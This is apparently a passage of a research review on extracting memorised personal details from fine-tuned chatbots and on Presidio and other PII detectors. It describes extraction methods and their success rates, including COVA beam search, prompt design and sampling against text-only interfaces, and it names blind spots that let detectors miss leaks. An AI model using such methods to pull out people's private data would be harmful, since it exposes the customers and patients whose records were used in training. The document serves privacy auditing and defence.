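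The added turns gave the assistant a reason to write out the personal details. In one conversation, a patient who has had an appendectomy asks for an email to her doctor that includes her date of birth, phone number and email address. She does not type these details, and the assistant fills them in, as a chatbot with a memory of earlier sessions might. Furukawa and Oprea put the details in the assistant's replies because standard supervised fine-tuning computes the loss only on the replies.

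This is close to the condition in which Schwarzschild and colleagues saw strong memorisation, though not in every conversation. Some tasks ask the assistant to edit the user's draft, or to pick a nearby clinic from a list that a program has already filtered by postcode, so the model could copy at least part of the answer from its input.

The main model was Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Furukawa and Oprea fully fine-tuned it and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, after five passes. To recover a detail, they used a search method called COVA, which keeps improbable beginnings in play for longer than ordinary methods do, because a correct answer can start with an unlikely token. It returns up to 50 complete candidates. These are the shares of attempts on the medical model in which the correct detail was among them:

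| What the tester knew | City | Email address | Date of birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 15.7% | 15.9% | 0.2% |
| Name and a short summary of the symptoms | 20.0% | 20.7% | 0.4% |
| The training record with personal details removed | 22.6% | 20.8% | 2.6% |

Fifty guesses is a generous allowance. With five, a tester who knew only the name found 2.5% of cities and 4.6% of email addresses.

Some of these hits would have happened without fine-tuning, so Furukawa and Oprea ran the same search on the base model. They left out New York and Los Angeles, which were the base model's output for nearly everyone. Fine-tuning raised city recovery by 4.7 percentage points when the tester knew only the name, by 7.9 with the summary and by 14.6 with the redacted record. For email addresses, the gain was 8.0 points from the name and 11.8 from the redacted record. In the legal chats, the tester recovered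 36% of cities from the name alone with the fine-tuned model and 30% with the base model. The base model's rate was high because the legal conversations came from fewer places, which made common cities good guesses.

Dates of birth were almost never recovered. Even a prompt that included the person's age and other background recovered only 1.5% of the dates in the medical data. By comparison, someone who knew the person's age and when they had stated it could list 50 dates from the right twelve months, and the list would include the correct date about 14% of the time.

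Larger models leaked more. With the summary and five guesses, fine-tuning lowered email recovery by 0.6 points in a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, but raised it by 4.8 points in the seven-billion-parameter version and 13.8 points in the 14-billion-parameter version. Other factors also mattered, since a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model leaked much less than Qwen or Llama models of similar size. How often a detail occurred in the data had no consistent effect, but no detail occurred more than about ten times.

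### Does it help to know more about the person?

Testers seem to recover more when they know more about a person, as in the table, but not always. Another of Furukawa and Oprea's prompts contained the person's name and imitated the style of the medical data, but described a generic complaint, such as a headache, instead of the person's own. With this prompt, city recovery was 14.7 points higher than for the base model, about the same increase as with the person's actual redacted record. In the legal chats, testers recovered 20.3% of email addresses with the generic prompt and only 13.6% with the redacted record.

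A familiar format may be enough to make the model recall what it has stored about a name. But the model may instead have learned which cities and email formats are common in the dataset, which would make 50 guesses more likely to include the right answer for anyone. Distinguishing these explanations would require a control model fine-tuned on other invented patients.

The email addresses help distinguish memorisation from guessing because Furukawa and Oprea added random letters and digits to many of them, as in tonya_xibnbj@yahoo.com. A model could copy "tonya" from the name in the prompt and guess a common provider, but it could plausibly produce "xibnbj" only by memorising it. The published rates combine such addresses with simpler ones. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) makes a broader case for separating them. From tests in 32 languages, it concludes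 that much of the leakage in earlier studies came from overlap between the prompt and the answer, and that testers should use prompts that reveal little of the answer.

When Furukawa and Oprea added eight public examples of other people's names paired with their details to the name-only prompt, recovery from the medical model fell from 15.7% to 5.0% for cities and from 15.9% to 8.0% for email addresses. Chen and colleagues had succeeded with pairs of this kind, but they fine-tuned the model on them and were trying to recover details from the base model's original training.

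### What can someone recover from text alone?

The booking-bot test can be run without knowing anything about any customer, but the values it recovers may not be traceable to anyone. Furukawa and Oprea's test requires at least a person's name, so a correct answer can be linked to that person. Zhang and colleagues' 67% is the share of shortlisted values that were real, while Furukawa and Oprea's 15.9% is the share of attempts that found the right address within 50 guesses. The two figures therefore cannot be used to compare how much the models leaked.

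Both studies assume that the tester can read token probabilities, but many customer-service bots return only text. These bots also normally hide their dialogue state, so an outsider would first have to get them to print it.

Without probabilities, someone can still sample many answers but has a much harder time picking out the true ones. In the booking-bot study, sampling without ranking gave a precision of about 15% for values and 14% for states. Adding Zhang and colleagues' ranking to the same method raised these to 70% and 42%. Furukawa and Oprea found a similar pattern in the medical data. From the name alone, ordinary top-k sampling, which needs only the generated text, found 8.6% of cities and 4.0% of email addresses, against 15.7% and 15.9% for COVA. With the redacted record, it found 9.1% and 6.2%, against 23.5% and 19.9% for COVA. The rates in this comparison are not averaged person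 by person, unlike those in the table.

Google's interface for Gemini 2.5 Flash gives only partial access to the model's probabilities, showing those of the 20 most likely next tokens, so Furukawa and Oprea ran a reduced version of COVA on a fine-tuned copy. Knowing only a person's name, they correctly guessed 8.1% of cities and 13.2% of email addresses within 50 attempts, compared with 2.9% and 5.5% before fine-tuning.

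Hiding the probabilities does not remove anything from the model, and patience can make up for some of what it conceals. If one response has a probability p of containing a certain detail, then n independent responses contain it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) and the auditing toolkit *PrivacyGuard* (2025) both base their measures of risk on this quantity. If a detail has a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in each response, it takes about 690 responses to have an even chance of seeing it, and about 3,000 to have a 95% chance. Limiting the number of queries therefore gives some protection against the leak of rarely produced details, but very little against the leak of one that appears in every fifth response. The company can read the model's probabilities and compute p from a single query, so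 it has no reason to test its own model by sampling alone.

In an early test that relied on text alone, Sun, Zemour and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train a version of GPT-3 on emails from the energy company Enron (*Does fine-tuning GPT-3 with the OpenAI API leak personally-identifiable information?*). One model learned from 149 emails to write an email from its subject line. When the researchers gave it each of those subject lines five times, its output contained 236 details from the training emails, about a quarter of the total.

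That result is mainly of historical interest. Subject lines from other emails produced almost as many matches, so the details were not closely tied to the prompts. GPT-3 may also have already been trained on the Enron archive, which had been public for about two decades. In a separate experiment, with a model that sorted emails into folders, Sun and colleagues excluded everything the base model could produce. The remaining details made up about 4% of those in the training data, and only one in 40 of the details in the output was correct. Most of the recovered details were companies, places, dates and sums of money, and about a fifth were people's names.

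### Real customer-support records

A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that tried to recover personal details from a model fine-tuned on real customer-support records. Several research groups had such records but used them for other purposes. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned models on real support conversations, but tested how well the models judged whether to share details given in the prompt. *TRACER* (2026) uses 36,841 real conversations between customers and merchants' service bots, but its researchers removed personal information before they began.

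Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestration-Free Customer Service Automation*, had more than 30,000 real dialogues from four Chinese banks, but they tested memorisation on MultiWOZ. They fine-tuned a Llama model with eight billion parameters on 1,000 MultiWOZ dialogues, blanked out customers' preferences, such as a price range or a type of food, and asked the model to choose the missing one from a list. It chose correctly much more often than a model trained on synthetic dialogues, which scored close to GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning. This is some evidence of memorisation, but GPT-3.5 is a different model and so not a proper control, and preferences like these do not identify anyone.

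The gap is understandable because companies can rarely share support records with the personal details left in, and removing those details leaves nothing to test for leakage. A company can still test its own model by planting canaries in its records. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend repeating such a test with the canary visible in the prompt, with it hidden, and with another secret in its place, because a low extraction rate under one set-up is poor evidence of a low rate under another.

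## How does Presidio find personal information in text?

A canary test only has to search for strings the company planted. Finding other personal details requires a detector, commonly Presidio, an open-source toolkit from Microsoft. Its analyser marks the details, and its anonymiser replaces or removes them. Measuring leakage requires only the analyser, while scrubbing a dataset before training requires both.

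According to Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer*, the analyser runs a set of smaller programs called recognisers, each of which detects one or more types of information. For each match, a recogniser returns the type (such as PERSON or PHONE_NUMBER), the start and end positions, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score is not a measured probability. Developers usually set it by hand, so a score of 0.5 does not mean that half of such matches are correct.

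### Patterns, checksums and names

Many recognisers rely on regular expressions, which are patterns that describe the format of a string. In Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer API Reference*, the recogniser for Aadhaar numbers (India's 12-digit identity numbers) uses the expression `\b[0-9]{12}\b`, which matches 12 digits in a row with no letter or digit directly before or after them. A match starts with a score of only 0.01, because many other things have 12 digits.

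Some recognisers then test the match with a checksum. A fixed formula determines the last digit of an Aadhaar number from the other 11, which helps to catch typing errors. The Aadhaar recogniser checks the last digit against this formula and also rejects numbers that start with 0 or 1 or read the same backwards. Numbers that pass get a score of 1, and the analyser discards the rest. About one random number in ten has the right last digit, so some numbers that aren't Aadhaar numbers still pass.

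Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* lists checksums for payment cards and international bank account numbers, but none for US bank accounts, passports or driving licences. Those recognisers rely only on the number's format and the surrounding words.

Names have no fixed format, so Presidio detects PERSON and LOCATION with a named-entity recognition model, which has learned from labelled text to recognise names by their form and the words around them. The default model comes from spaCy, an open-source language-processing library, and users can substitute others. The spaCy model gives no confidence for individual names, so Presidio assigns them all the same score, 0.85 by default. Raising the score threshold therefore cannot separate doubtful names from clear ones, because it either keeps them all or removes them all.

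### From raw matches to results

After the recognisers have run, the analyser looks for context words. The Aadhaar recogniser has two, "aadhaar" and "uidai", the initials of the authority that issues the numbers. If a context word appears shortly before a match, that match's score rises by 0.35 under the default settings. The default method also accepts a context word inside a longer word. Presidio's *Changelog* (2026) gives the example of "lic" matching "duplicate", and since February 2026 users have been able to require whole-word matches.

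Next, the analyser removes duplicates. It ranks the matches by score and drops any match that lies inside a higher-ranked match of the same type. It does not compare matches of different types, so one string can produce several results. For example, it can label tonya_xibnbj@yahoo.com as an EMAIL_ADDRESS and yahoo.com as a URL, so adding up the results would count one leaked detail twice.

Finally, the analyser removes results below a confidence threshold and any on the user's allow list. The default threshold is 0, so even a match with a score of 0.01 is kept. Haystack, a toolkit for building language applications from the software company deepset, sets the default to 0.35 in its Presidio component. The two defaults can give different counts for the same text.

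Matches of different types can overlap, but the anonymiser can replace each character only once. If two matches cover exactly the same text, it keeps the one with the higher score. If one match contains another, it keeps the longer one, even if the longer one has the lower score. If two matches overlap only partly, it replaces both and puts the two placeholders side by side.

By default, the placeholder is the name of the type, so "Patrick Schug" becomes PERSON. The anonymiser can also delete, mask, encrypt or hash the text. Hashing turns a string into a code that is hard to reverse. In older versions the same name always produced the same code, which let researchers count distinct names without seeing them. Since February 2026, Presidio has added random data before hashing by default, so the same name gets a different code each time unless the user keeps that data constant. With the default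 setting, counting distinct codes would greatly overstate the number of distinct names.

### The sample dialogue, step by step

The CustomerSim dialogue about the missing pot contains no phone number or link, so suppose the bot ends by inviting the customer to call 212-555-5555 or visit www.example.com/help, the shop's own site. With default settings, the analyser should treat the details as follows:

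| Text | Recogniser | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Patrick Schug | spaCy model | PERSON |
| 212-555-5555 | Phone recogniser | PHONE_NUMBER |
| www.example.com/help | URL recogniser | URL |
| "several days ago" | Date recognition | DATE_TIME |
| 843-58572-7002 | None | Probably missed |
| AGZIM5T6KL | None | Probably missed, or mistaken for a name |

The phone recogniser uses a software library of national numbering rules, so it can reject strings that only look like phone numbers. By default, it covers only some countries. When the user sadathknorket asked about missed numbers in *presidio sometimes misses very crucial information such telephone number*, a reply gave this limited coverage as the reason. The URL recogniser checks that the address ends in a real top-level domain, such as .com.

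Presidio has no built-in type for order numbers, and the hyphenated order number 843-58572-7002 doesn't fit any of the obvious alternatives. The Aadhaar recogniser accepts 12 unbroken digits or three groups of four, but this number has groups of three, five and four. None of the groups is long enough for a US bank account number, which has 8 to 17 digits. The whole number has 12 digits, two too many for a US phone number. Presidio would probably not flag this order number if the support bot leaked it to a stranger.

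The result changes if the customer leaves out the hyphens. The string 843585727002 is the right length for a US bank account number, and Presidio's recogniser for those numbers has no checksum test that could reject it. The string also happens to pass every test for an Aadhaar number, India's identity number, including the checksum, so the Aadhaar recogniser would give it a score of 1. Presidio has left that recogniser off by default since July 2025 to avoid false positives like this one, but a company with Indian customers might well turn it on.

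Presidio has no built-in type for the tracking number either. The spaCy model might still label AGZIM5T6KL as a person or place, since unfamiliar capitalised strings are often names. The analyser would then find a sensitive span but report the wrong type, and a table of results by type would show a leaked name where there was none.

### A recogniser for order numbers

A developer can add the missing type in a few lines of Python:

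```python
from presidio_analyzer import AnalyzerEngine, Pattern, PatternRecognizer

order_recogniser = PatternRecognizer(
    supported_entity="ORDER_NUMBER",
    patterns=[Pattern("order number", r"\b\d{3}-\d{5}-\d{4}\b", 0.3)],
    context=["order"],
)

analyzer = AnalyzerEngine()
analyzer.registry.add_recognizer(order_recogniser)
results = analyzer.analyze(text=dialogue, language="en", score_threshold=0.5)
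```

The pattern matches groups of three, five and four digits, separated by hyphens. A match alone scores 0.3, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so Presidio discards it. If the word "order" appears shortly before the match, the score rises to 0.65 and Presidio keeps the match. The threshold applies to every entity type, so it also removes weak matches from the other recognisers.

Context words are less reliable in dialogue. In the sample, "order" appears in the bot's question but not in the customer's reply, so the analyser drops a correct match if the company analyses each turn separately. The developer can prevent this by passing "order" to the analyser as outside context or by giving the pattern a starting score above the threshold.

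This recogniser could flag numbers that aren't real order numbers. An invoice or spare-part number might have the same grouping, and in a support chat almost any number has the word "order" nearby. The default matching would also count "border" or "recorder" as context. The pattern matches the last three groups of a longer code such as 12-843-58572-7002, because a hyphen counts as a word boundary. It would also match a made-up example in a help message, such as one explaining that order numbers look like 123-45678-9012. Numbers invented by the model match too, since the recogniser tests only their format.

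A company can rule out most of these errors because it knows its own order numbers. Presidio's pattern recognisers have a validation step, normally used for checksums, and a developer could use it to look up each match in the order database. A recogniser can also search for a fixed list of strings, giving each match a score of 1 by default. Either method would still miss an order number typed in an unexpected format.

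Tracking numbers are harder to describe. The obvious pattern, `\b[A-Z0-9]{10}\b`, would match words such as "understand" and "appreciate", because Presidio's pattern recognisers ignore capitalisation by default. Requiring at least one digit would exclude these words but still match a ten-digit phone number written without hyphens. It would also miss the about 4% of random ten-character tracking numbers that contain only letters.

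### When is a detected span a privacy problem?

Microsoft defines an entity as a span of text that can directly identify an individual, but many of Presidio's built-in types are much broader. LOCATION includes bodies of water, DATE_TIME includes phrases like "several days ago", and URL includes any web address. In the sample dialogue, Presidio correctly labels www.example.com/help as a URL, but the link goes to the shop's own help page and identifies no customer. If a support bot learned to end every chat with this link, Presidio would correctly detect thousands of URLs even if the bot leaked no personal information.

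An allow list can remove such results, but in exact mode it excludes only strings identical to an entry, so the company would have to list every page of its site. In regular-expression mode, it excludes any result that contains a match for an entry, so an entry for example.com would also exclude www.example.com/track/AGZIM5T6KL, a link that could lead a stranger to Patrick Schug's parcel.

Presidio also gives the same type, PHONE_NUMBER, to the shop's public helpline and the customer's private mobile number. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) reports that some datasets for training and testing detectors label business phone numbers and others do not. It also describes a benchmark, SPY, that labels an identifier only when it refers to the author of the text. In a message written by the customer, that rule covers the customer's own number but not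 the helpline.

Text can also identify someone without containing any of Presidio's built-in types. A reply about the only customer who ordered a left-handed cello might let an acquaintance recognise that person. Presidio would mark nothing, because the reply contains no name, number or address.

### How other detectors work

With GLiNER-style models, the user supplies the text and a list of labels for the types of information to find, such as "person" and "order number". The model represents each label and each candidate span as a list of numbers, calculates how well they match, and returns the spans that score above a threshold. The user can therefore add a type without writing a new pattern or training the model further. Because the model also uses the surrounding words, it could recognise an order number with or without hyphens, but it might also return invoice numbers, since the label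 doesn't specify how the company's order numbers differ from them.

A later version, GLiNER2, accepts descriptions as well as labels, which could help with such distinctions. Hsu and Berlin note that popular models in this family reprocess the labels with every text, so longer descriptions make them slower. Another variant, GLiNER Guard, processes the labels once and stores the result. Its full system still uses rules to find phone numbers and tax numbers.

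OpenAI's Privacy Filter has a fixed set of eight categories: people, addresses, dates, email addresses, phone numbers, account numbers, URLs and secrets. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (Sadani and Kumar, 2026) reports that it has about 1.5 billion parameters but uses only about 50 million for each token. OpenAI adapted it from a language model that predicts the next token into one that classifies every token in the text, using the words on both sides.

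Each token gets a tag that shows whether it begins, continues or ends a sensitive span, forms a whole span by itself, or lies outside any span. If "Patrick" and "Schug" were one token each, the correct tags would be "begin person" and "end person". The program allows only valid sequences of tags, so a span cannot end before it begins.

Privacy Filter is also meant to distinguish private details from public ones, which Presidio's URL recogniser does not do. It should ideally ignore the shop's help page and mark a customer's personal homepage. But what it treats as private depends on its training, so a company with a different definition may have to fine-tune it. The closest category for an order number is account number, and it is hard to predict from that name whether the model would apply it to 843-58572-7002.

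A general-purpose language model can also detect personal information if the prompt explains what to mark. Hsu and Berlin gave GPT-5 Mini a written definition of each category, covering the evidence required, the text to include in the span and how to treat common borderline cases. The model returned the categories, the exact spans and a reason for each decision. The definitions count a number presented as a payment card number even if it fails the checksum. Presidio would discard that number, so it would miss a customer's card number that a fine-tuned model reproduced with one wrong digit.

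Examples can replace definitions. In *CTIGuardian* (Batan Arachchige, Vatsalan and colleagues, 2025), a language model screens requests to another model, which the researchers had fine-tuned on reports of cyberattacks. A few handwritten examples show the screening model which requests are for sensitive details, including indirect ones such as asking for the rest of a partial IP address. The screening model refuses those requests and removes sensitive details from the answers to other requests.

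Running a large model on every reply is slow and can be expensive, and using a cloud service sends possible personal information to another company. The model may also misquote a span, so a program has to check that the returned text occurs in the original. To avoid the running cost, Hsu and Berlin used GPT-5 Mini to label about 1.12 million examples, then trained a detector with only 141 million parameters on the labels.

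Presidio can run some of these alternatives as recognisers. It has one for GLiNER, and the package page for Presidio (2026) describes others that prompt a language model, either on the user's computer or through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Two studies that used Presidio may therefore have relied on quite different detectors, unless they ran the same recognisers with the same settings.

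## How accurate are automated detectors?

To measure a detector's accuracy, researchers run it on text in which someone has already marked the personal details, then compare its results with those marks. Precision is the share of flagged spans that are truly personal information, and recall is the share of true personal information that the detector flags. Many studies combine the two into F1, their harmonic mean:

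F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a detector with perfect recall and a precision of 0.1 has an F1 of only 0.18. In studies from 2026, Presidio's overall F1 ranges from about 0.2 to 0.89. Some of that variation comes from differences in the rules for deciding which detections are correct.

### Scoring the same result in five ways

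Suppose a support bot writes, "Order 843-58572-7002 for Patrick Schug will go to 14 Mill Lane, Boston, within several days. The driver will ring 212-555-5555." An annotator marks four details: the order number, the name, the full address and the phone number. A detector also returns four spans, but it misses the order number. It labels "Patrick Schug" as a person, "Boston" as a location, and both "several days" and the phone number as dates.

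| Rule for a correct detection | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact span, correct type | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Exact span, any type | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Overlapping span, correct type | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Overlapping span, any type | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Per document: the reply contains personal information and the detector flags something | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

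The best scoring rule depends on what the detector is for. Per-document scoring is enough for a company that only wants to hold back suspicious replies. A table of leaks by type requires a rule that checks the type. For scrubbing, the type hardly matters, but the rule should check that the detector found the whole span, because replacing only "Boston" in "14 Mill Lane, Boston" leaves the street address in the text. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a robustness test that counts overlapping spans as matches, therefore describes its own scores as an optimistic upper bound for redaction.

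The choice of scoring rule can also change which detector scores higher. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records. OpenAI's Privacy Filter had an F1 of 0.51 when any overlapping span of the correct type counted as a match, but only 0.17 when the span had to match exactly. GLiNER's F1 fell only from 0.32 to 0.29, which put it ahead of Privacy Filter under exact matching.

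Measured accuracy also depends on whether a repeated value is counted once or every time it appears. If a bot ends a thousand replies with the same harmless link and a detector flags it each time, counting spans gives a thousand false positives, while counting distinct values gives one. *Scalable PII Discovery in Mobile App Databases via Hypothesis-Driven Search* (2026) counts distinct values and reports an F1 of 0.27 for Presidio on data stored by phone apps.

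### Dates, names and places in conversation

Furukawa and Oprea tested Presidio on their medical and legal chats. These are the results for each type:

| Type | Precision (correct type) | Recall (correct type) | Recall (any type) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phone number | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Name | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| URL | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Location | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
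| Date | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Presidio found every date that counted as personal, but about seven in eight spans it labelled as dates were wrong. Furukawa and Oprea saw it label medication quantities and postcodes as dates. Some of the other errors may have been real dates, because the researchers were interested in dates of birth, while Presidio's DATE_TIME type covers any date or time. Presidio also labelled some clinics, law firms and street addresses as people, which helps explain its low precision for names. It flagged nearly all the phone numbers but gave about a fifth of them the wrong type.

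The published results for the medical and legal chats are identical to two decimal places in 23 of 24 cases. Two separate datasets would be very unlikely to match this closely, so it is safer to treat the results as one measurement rather than two independent ones.

Mathematics lessons produce even more false dates. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) ran Presidio on 1,000 online tutoring sessions with about 116,000 messages. Presidio's precision was 0.25 and its recall 0.75. It wrongly flagged 3,386 spans as dates and 344 as US driving licences, although the dataset contained only three real dates and two real licences. In the parts of the sessions with the most mathematics, precision fell to 0.14.

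Dates account for most of Presidio's low precision. Based on the published counts, ignoring dates would raise its overall precision from 0.25 to about 0.60 and leave its recall almost unchanged.

Recall is harder to interpret because of how the researchers built the dataset. The tutoring company had already removed personal details with its own version of Presidio before sharing the sessions. A language model then judged which removals were correct, looked for details the company had missed, and filled the gaps with invented details. A version of Presidio had already caught many of the details marked in the dataset, so Presidio's measured recall is probably higher than it would be on untouched chats.

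Presidio can miss names in informal writing. In examples that Zhou and colleagues constructed from names the company's system had missed, Presidio finds the name in "hey Olivia" but not in "hey olivia", and in "Hi Alex," but not in "Hi Alex" without the comma. Customers who type quickly on a phone also leave out capitals and commas, so a fine-tuned model that imitates their writing could leak names in a form that Presidio often misses.

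The researchers also tested six general-purpose language models. Gemini 3 Pro, given a prompt that identified the mathematical passages, did best, with a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.76. It made far fewer false detections than Presidio but missed about as many real personal details.

### Fixed formats and sensitive facts

Presidio does well on identifiers with a distinctive format. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) examined a public collection of scanned documents from lawsuits against tobacco companies and tested four detectors on 1,773 documents that people had checked by hand. Presidio found the Social Security number in 97% of the documents that had one, compared with 93% for Google's detector, 77% for Amazon's and 70% for Microsoft's Azure service.

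These figures are per-document recall for a single type, and they do not account for false positives. Larson and Leach recorded 11 types of sensitive information in the collection, including seven that none of the four detectors supported. The detectors also could not distinguish a home address from an employer's. The researchers therefore relied on people to find the sensitive details.

Presidio did worst on the REDACT records, which cover 51 types of information in 25 languages. Its micro-F1, which pools all the details and so gives common types the most weight, was 0.195 with overlapping spans. Its macro-F1, which gives each type equal weight, was only 0.063 because Presidio found almost nothing for many types.

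Vats and colleagues also grouped the details by sensitivity. The highest level included religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation, health, criminal offences and dates of birth. Presidio's recall at that level was 0.07, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4.1 and 0.77 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A phrase such as "diagnosed with asthma" has no fixed format, so a detector has to identify it as medical information from its meaning.

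A support bot that leaks a customer's illness could therefore pass a Presidio check. But the results are weaker evidence of Presidio's accuracy on English support chats, because only 40 of the 1,000 records were in English. The text was also synthetic, and Vats and colleagues acknowledge that it may state facts such as a person's religion more plainly than real text does, which would make those facts easier for language models to find.

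Presidio's recall on disguised details in REDACT was 0.07, but some of those misses would be correct in a leakage test. REDACT counts masks such as "[NAME]" as disguised personal information, and a fine-tuned model that outputs "[NAME]" has not leaked a name. Presidio's recall of 0.02 on partial details, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number, is a more serious weakness, because support bots often confirm an account by its last digits.

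### Customer-service dialogue

In the test closest to customer support, *Anonymous-by-Construction* (Albanese, Ronco and D'Ippolito, 2026) tested tools on the Action-Based Conversations Dataset, a collection of more than 10,000 conversations between people playing customers and agents. It counted how many of the invented customers' details remained after each tool had cleaned the text. Presidio removed 56% and Google's detector removed 65%. Two language models run on the researchers' own computers each removed 99%.

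The details were names, usernames, email addresses, phone numbers, account IDs, order IDs, street addresses and postcodes. Presidio has no built-in type for usernames, account IDs or order IDs, which probably explains many of its misses. Adding recognisers for them, like the order-number recogniser described earlier, would probably raise its recall considerably.

The language models' 99% recall shows that they can clean support chats thoroughly, but not that they can pick out personal details precisely enough to count leaks. Their prompt told them to replace all numbers, names and other nouns with realistic alternatives. Albanese and colleagues measured only recall for this part of the test, and a program that replaced every word would score 100%.

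Das and colleagues ran two online surveys in which people judged detectors on CustomerSim, the source of the dialogue with Patrick Schug. Each survey had 40 participants and ten samples. In one, participants saw annotations from GPT-4 and Presidio side by side and consistently chose GPT-4's as the more accurate.

In the other survey, participants rated each tool's annotations as accurate, under-annotated (missing something sensitive), over-annotated (marking something harmless) or mixed (both). Seventy-five percent of participants rated GPT-4's annotations as accurate. Participants mostly rated Presidio's as mixed or under-annotated.

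The survey measures opinions on a small number of samples, not precision or recall. The comparison also favoured GPT-4, because GPT-4's prompt listed tracking data as an example of private information, while Presidio has no entity type for it. Even so, the ratings match the mix of misses and false detections expected from Presidio on the Patrick Schug dialogue.

Das and colleagues used GPT-4's annotations for their main results, then repeated the analysis with Presidio's. The overall comparison between training methods did not change. A detector that is too inaccurate to count leaks may therefore still show which of two models leaks more, if it makes similar errors on both.

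### When most replies contain nothing personal

A detector's precision depends on how common personal details are in the text. Let q be the share of replies that contain a particular type of detail, R the detector's recall on those replies, and F its false-alarm rate, which is the share of the other replies that it flags. Then

precision = q · R / (q · R + (1 − q) · F)

Suppose a detector has a recall of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 5%. On a benchmark in which half the texts contain a phone number, its precision is 0.95. If a company runs it on 100,000 replies from a support bot, of which 100 contain a customer's phone number, the detector finds 90 of them but also flags 4,995 of the other replies, so its precision is less than 0.02. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would wrongly flag only about 100 replies, and its precision would be 0.47.

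Benchmarks often contain far more personal information than real conversations do. The REDACT records average 24 personal details each, while the tutoring sessions have fewer than two per 100 messages. A detector can therefore score well on a benchmark and still produce mostly false alarms on real conversations.

For this reason, Hsu and Berlin compared detectors at a fixed false-alarm rate. They ran each detector on 100,000 real chatbot conversations from WildChat, a public collection. For each type of information, they chose the lowest confidence threshold at which the detector wrongly flagged no more than 0.1% of the conversations. They then measured recall at those thresholds on two benchmarks. They counted a detection as correct if the detector recognised that the text contained that type of information.

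On one of the benchmarks, all four detectors found at least 98% of the email addresses. Recall varied much more on payment card numbers. Hsu and Berlin's own detector had a recall of 0.98, compared with 0.69 for a GLiNER model from NVIDIA and 0.57 for a GLiNER2 model from Fastino. OpenAI's Privacy Filter was left out of the card number comparison because none of its categories matched closely enough. Privacy Filter had the highest recall on phone numbers, at 0.95, compared with 0.90 for Hsu and Berlin's detector.

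The false-alarm limit applies to each type separately, so a detector that looks for seven types could wrongly flag up to 0.7% of conversations. Hsu and Berlin also judged false alarms by the same written definitions they had used to label their detector's training data, which may have given that detector an advantage over the others.

The comparison did not include Presidio, and it covered only structured identifiers, not names. Presidio gives all names the same score by default, so this kind of tuning would not work for them. A company that found too much text wrongly flagged as names would have to change the underlying model or add a filter.

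### Why no single figure carries over

Different label definitions can change a score even when the detector's output stays the same. Hsu and Berlin scored their detector against both the benchmarks' original labels and their own. On one benchmark, its recall for Social Security numbers was 0.92 with their labels and 0.24 with the original ones. The original labels often classified a string as a particular identifier without supporting context. For example, the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" was labelled as a passport number, although nothing else in the sentence suggested a passport.

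The new labels are also open to dispute. When two other language models reviewed a sample of the disagreements on that benchmark, their judgements matched the new labels in only 68% and 72% of cases.

Other datasets mark different information as personal. Larson and Leach did not mark names, because names appear on almost every letterhead and most are not sensitive by themselves. Roller, Czehmann and colleagues (2026), in *DialogPII*, created dialogues in 11 languages, including calls to an insurer's customer support. They marked anything that could help identify a speaker, including professions, family relationships, product names and quantities. They would mark "seven weeks" but not "a couple days ago", so they would probably count Presidio's detection of "several days ago" in the CustomerSim dialogue as an error.

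The types of personal information a study includes strongly affect a detector's overall score. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) tested Presidio on 1,124 short synthetic queries and reported overall precision of 0.86, recall of 0.93 and F1 of 0.89. These scores cover only 11 types that Presidio can detect at least approximately, and leave out street addresses, organisations and several others. REDACT includes many types that Presidio does not support and counts them all as misses.

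A detector's recall also depends on the mix of types of personal information in the dataset. If 60% of the personal details in a company's chats are names and email addresses and 40% are order and tracking numbers, and Presidio finds all the names and addresses but none of the numbers, its recall is 0.60. With the same settings, its recall could be close to 1 at a company whose chats rarely contain such numbers.

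Writing style affects recall even when the types of personal information stay the same. In *Mind the Gap*, Presidio's recall fell from 0.89 to 0.78 on text of a different kind, while its precision barely changed. Support calls are likely to be harder still. Roller and colleagues point out that people on calls interrupt each other, leave sentences unfinished and refer back to what they said earlier.

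Settings account for some of the remaining variation. The study of phone apps used a confidence threshold of 0.4, while Presidio's default is 0. Zhou and colleagues tried two spaCy models for names. The larger, transformer-based one raised Presidio's recall from 0.75 to 0.78 but lowered its precision from 0.25 to 0.23. A published figure therefore applies to the set-up, labels and kind of text used in that study. None of the studies above measured both precision and recall on real customer-support chats.

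### The case for Presidio

Presidio is free and runs on a company's own computers, so text that may contain personal details stays in-house. It is also fast enough to check every reply. Jathanna's tool, which combines pattern matching, a small neural network and one of the spaCy models that Presidio can use, adds about 26 milliseconds per query. Jathanna estimates that a large language model on an ordinary computer would take one to ten seconds.

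Presidio should return the same results for the same text if its version, model and settings stay the same. This matters when a company retests its support bot after retraining, because a change in the detector could look like a change in leakage. A language model run on the company's own computers can also give repeatable results if the company fixes its version and settings, but the provider of a cloud model may update or withdraw it.

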